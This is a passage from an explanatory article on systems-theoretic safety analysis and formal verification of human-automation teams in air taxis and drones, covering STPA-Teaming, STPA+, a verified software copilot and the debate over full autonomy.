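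*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of an operator who approves plans that software proposes for a group of drones. Approval comes too late, when the plan no longer suits the mission, because the software updates the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one. Neither the operator nor the software has failed in the usual sense, and a more reliable computer would not help.

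British studies of air taxis extend such an analysis beyond the aircraft to the regulator and the aerodrome. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) examines a flight from London Heliport phase by phase, starting with the regulator's preparations. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) includes a case where an aerodrome fails to tell an arriving air taxi to hold outside when the aerodrome's holding area is full, which increases the risk of a mid-air collision. *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements* (2025), funded by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, attributes one late instruction to an aerodrome's high workload while it manages several aircraft, and proposes a requirement that the aerodrome manage its workload.

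Standard STPA gives less guidance on cases where several people and machines control the same aircraft. Kopeikin's MIT doctoral thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, therefore develops an extension called STPA-Teaming, which analysts use to find unsafe combinations of commands as well as unsafe individual ones.

Suppose the supervisor and the automation can each send the air taxi to a northern or a southern vertiport. Each of them can give or withhold each command, which makes 16 combinations. If neither gives a command because each expects the other to, there is a gap. If the automation commands north and the supervisor commands south, there is an overlap, like the opposed protections described earlier.

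The order of commands matters too. If the supervisor passes the air taxi to a colleague just before sending it south, each may believe the other has sent the command. The confirmation step in a handover guards against this. With three controllers and three commands, the number of combinations rises from 16 to 512, without considering timing. Kopeikin developed an algorithm that keeps this growth manageable and automates part of the search.

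To explain how unsafe combinations arise, analysts examine nine "dynamics", or ways in which controllers work together. On the air taxi, they could look like this:

| Dynamic | Example |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The supervisor and the automation agree on whether the destination is open |
| Lateral coordination | Two air taxis agree which way each will turn |
| Mutually closing control loops | The supervisor chooses the site, and the automation flies the approach |
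| Shared authority | Both can command a diversion |
| Transfer of authority | The supervisor passes the aircraft to a colleague |
| Dynamic authority | The automation may choose a new destination only while the link is down |
| Dynamic hierarchy | A fleet manager who normally advises the supervisor takes charge during a storm |
| Dynamic membership | Another supervisor joins the team during an emergency |
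| Dynamic connectivity | The link fails and later returns |

The destination's closure during a lost link involves several of these at once. The connection changes, so authority should change too, and the supervisor and the automation may disagree about whether the destination is open.

Kopeikin and colleagues looked for the nine dynamics in 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, involving people, machines, or both. The examples ranged from drone light shows to fighters' ground-collision avoidance. All nine dynamics appeared, and systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than those in service. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems. Neogi and colleagues add that Kopeikin's team found most of the examples while reviewing literature on teaming, which probably skewed the sample towards complex interactions. The survey shows that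 designers are proposing systems with these dynamics, but not how common such systems will be.

In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, Kopeikin found causes of unsafe control that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one case analysed by the method's developer, and it does not show that the method finds every cause. According to Neogi and colleagues, analysts still rely on rules of thumb to uncover some new scenarios.

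In a Norwegian certification programme for drones, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues use a related method, a version of STPA extended for coordination (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026). Thomas and Van Houdt assessed basic STPA in an FAA-sponsored report, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (2024), which is not FAA policy.

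### Scenarios missing from the model

Engineers can also use software to check a formal model of a design against its safety requirements, but the check cannot find problems that the model leaves out. If the model of the air taxi assumes that news of a closure always arrives, even an exhaustive check will miss the flight to the closed pad.

STPA+, a variant of STPA from a team led by Iowa State University, is meant to find these omissions before the check. In *A new safety-guided design methodology to complement model-based safety analysis*, Sun and Fleming (2022) use it to derive the design from the hazards, whereas STPA starts from an existing design. STPA+ focuses on hazards that arise without a component failure, and it has three parts.

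One part limits when an action may start and stop, as well as how the aircraft performs it. For the air taxi's diversion, the first 10 minutes are a "can-start" window, because leaving and waiting are both safe. Minutes 10 to 12 are a "must-start" window, because leaving any later would use the emergency reserve. A "must-not-start" window covers any time when leaving would be dangerous.

These windows can show a conflict that the energy calculation leaves out. If other traffic blocks the way to the alternate from minute 9 to minute 13, the air taxi has to leave before minute 9. A default action at minute 10 would be too late, even though the aircraft would still have energy to spare. The designer should therefore base the supervisor's time limit on everything that could prevent the default action, and update it during the flight.

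Another part pairs each limit in the model with the assumptions that make it valid. Sun and Fleming give the example of an air taxi descending at a constant angle. It can hold angles within a certain range only if it has enough charge and the crosswind is not too strong. The vertiport also sets a minimum angle, to keep the aircraft clear of a neighbouring pad. If an emergency puts that pad into use, the aircraft has to descend more steeply. A model that records only the usual minimum would wrongly classify a too-shallow approach as safe.

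The last part examines the decisions of whoever controls the aircraft, human or machine. It looks for cases in which:

- no safe decision exists;
- a decision that was safe becomes unsafe;
- a decision comes too late;
- delays in the system change the effect of a decision.

After losing its link, the air taxi could safely continue to its destination until the vertiport closed, so it needs a way to revise its decision to continue. STPA+ gives engineers a list of such problems to look for, but they still have to identify the right limits and assumptions for each aircraft.

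### Verifying a pilot and a software copilot

A project by Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology shows what a formal check can establish about people and automation working together. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, developed a software copilot for a simulated AW609, an aircraft that can take off vertically. A human pilot aboard made the final decisions in two scenarios:

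- Unreliable sensor: tall buildings disturb the satellite position. The software compares it with positions from a laser sensor and a motion sensor, and warns the pilot. The pilot agrees or disagrees that the satellite position is unreliable.
- Aborted landing: the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts. The software recommends another site and route with its reasons, and the pilot accepts them or asks for alternatives.

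The researchers wrote formal rules for how the software and the pilot are expected to behave. They proved that if both follow the rules, the team has nine properties, mostly about the choice of position sensor. For example, the software does not change sensors if the pilot disagrees with its warning. An unreliable sensor stays in use only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable alternative was available a moment earlier.

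They also checked the software itself with 24 queries for the unreliable sensor and 26 for the aborted landing. The work exposed several mistakes before flight. For instance, the software ignored the pilot's choice after an aborted landing and could recommend a sensor without checking that it was reliable. However, the software and the model of the team did not match exactly, so some checks covered only the intent of a requirement, not its precise wording.

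The proof about the team assumes that the pilot answers every warning about an unreliable sensor. One of the nine properties restates this assumption, so it provides no evidence about real pilots. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot impose requirements on a human as they can on software. A display can prevent some errors, for example by disabling the abort command when the aircraft is not landing, but it cannot make a busy pilot answer.

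Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) later removed this assumption in *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*. When the modelled pilot did not respond, two requirements failed. The first was the requirement that the pilot respond. The second failure was more serious, because the aircraft kept using an unreliable sensor when a reliable one was available.

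The newer design switches sensors automatically if the error is serious enough and the pilot does not respond within five seconds. The pilot can veto the switch but no longer has to approve it, which gives the aircraft a useful default action. But the researchers scripted the pilot's responses, so their simulations did not test whether a real pilot could judge the warning in five seconds. The earlier time budget allowed a remote pilot at least 18 seconds to notice a problem, orient and decide. If pilots aboard are nearly as slow, the software will usually switch before they can object.

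The assignment for the air taxi's closed destination fails when an expected answer does not come, as did the first version of the software copilot. Designers who formally verify a team should therefore repeat the check for cases where the human answers late, wrongly or not at all.

### Is full autonomy the goal?

Neogi and colleagues describe a disagreement about the goal of this work. Some people want full autonomy, while others want whichever division of work between people and machines is safest and handles surprises best.

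There is a good case for full autonomy. An aircraft that can lose its link must be able to respond acceptably to every contingency without human help. Once it can, a supervisor adds delay, monitoring work and the possibility of conflicting commands. Each transfer of control between human and machine is another opportunity for error, and any proof about the human-machine team depends on assumptions about how the human behaves. A fully autonomous aircraft avoids these problems, though its safety case still depends on assumptions about its sensors and surroundings.

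The reason to seek the best division of work is that people can handle emergencies that designers did not anticipate. Researchers know little about how people do this, so the ability is hard to build into a machine. Neogi and colleagues expect electric air taxis to rely on people for this ability for the foreseeable future. But Bainbridge's ironies suggest that people can use it only if the division of work keeps them informed and in practice.

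*GURU* (2026) takes a similar position on large teams of drones. It aims to move people from continuous piloting to setting goals and limits, handling exceptions and authorising actions, while the aircraft do the time-critical work. It cites a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. Both sides could use this example, since the commander set the mission but the aircraft had to manage without contact in those trials.

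For the air taxi, both goals lead to full autonomy in avoiding a collision and stabilising the aircraft after a rotor failure, but they differ on how to handle the ill passenger. A designer who aims for full autonomy would keep the supervisor only until software could make the decision. A designer who seeks the best division of work might keep the supervisor even then, so that a person is accountable for a choice that affects several passengers.

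The best division of work between humans and automation is the better goal for now, because it allows full autonomy wherever a human would make things worse, without assuming that this will be true of every contingency. Finding that division requires evidence of what people contribute. Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new arrangements gradually, starting with operations whose public benefits justify some unknown risk, such as wildfire fighting and hurricane relief. Operators could record each human intervention and compare its result with a simulation of what the automation would have done alone.
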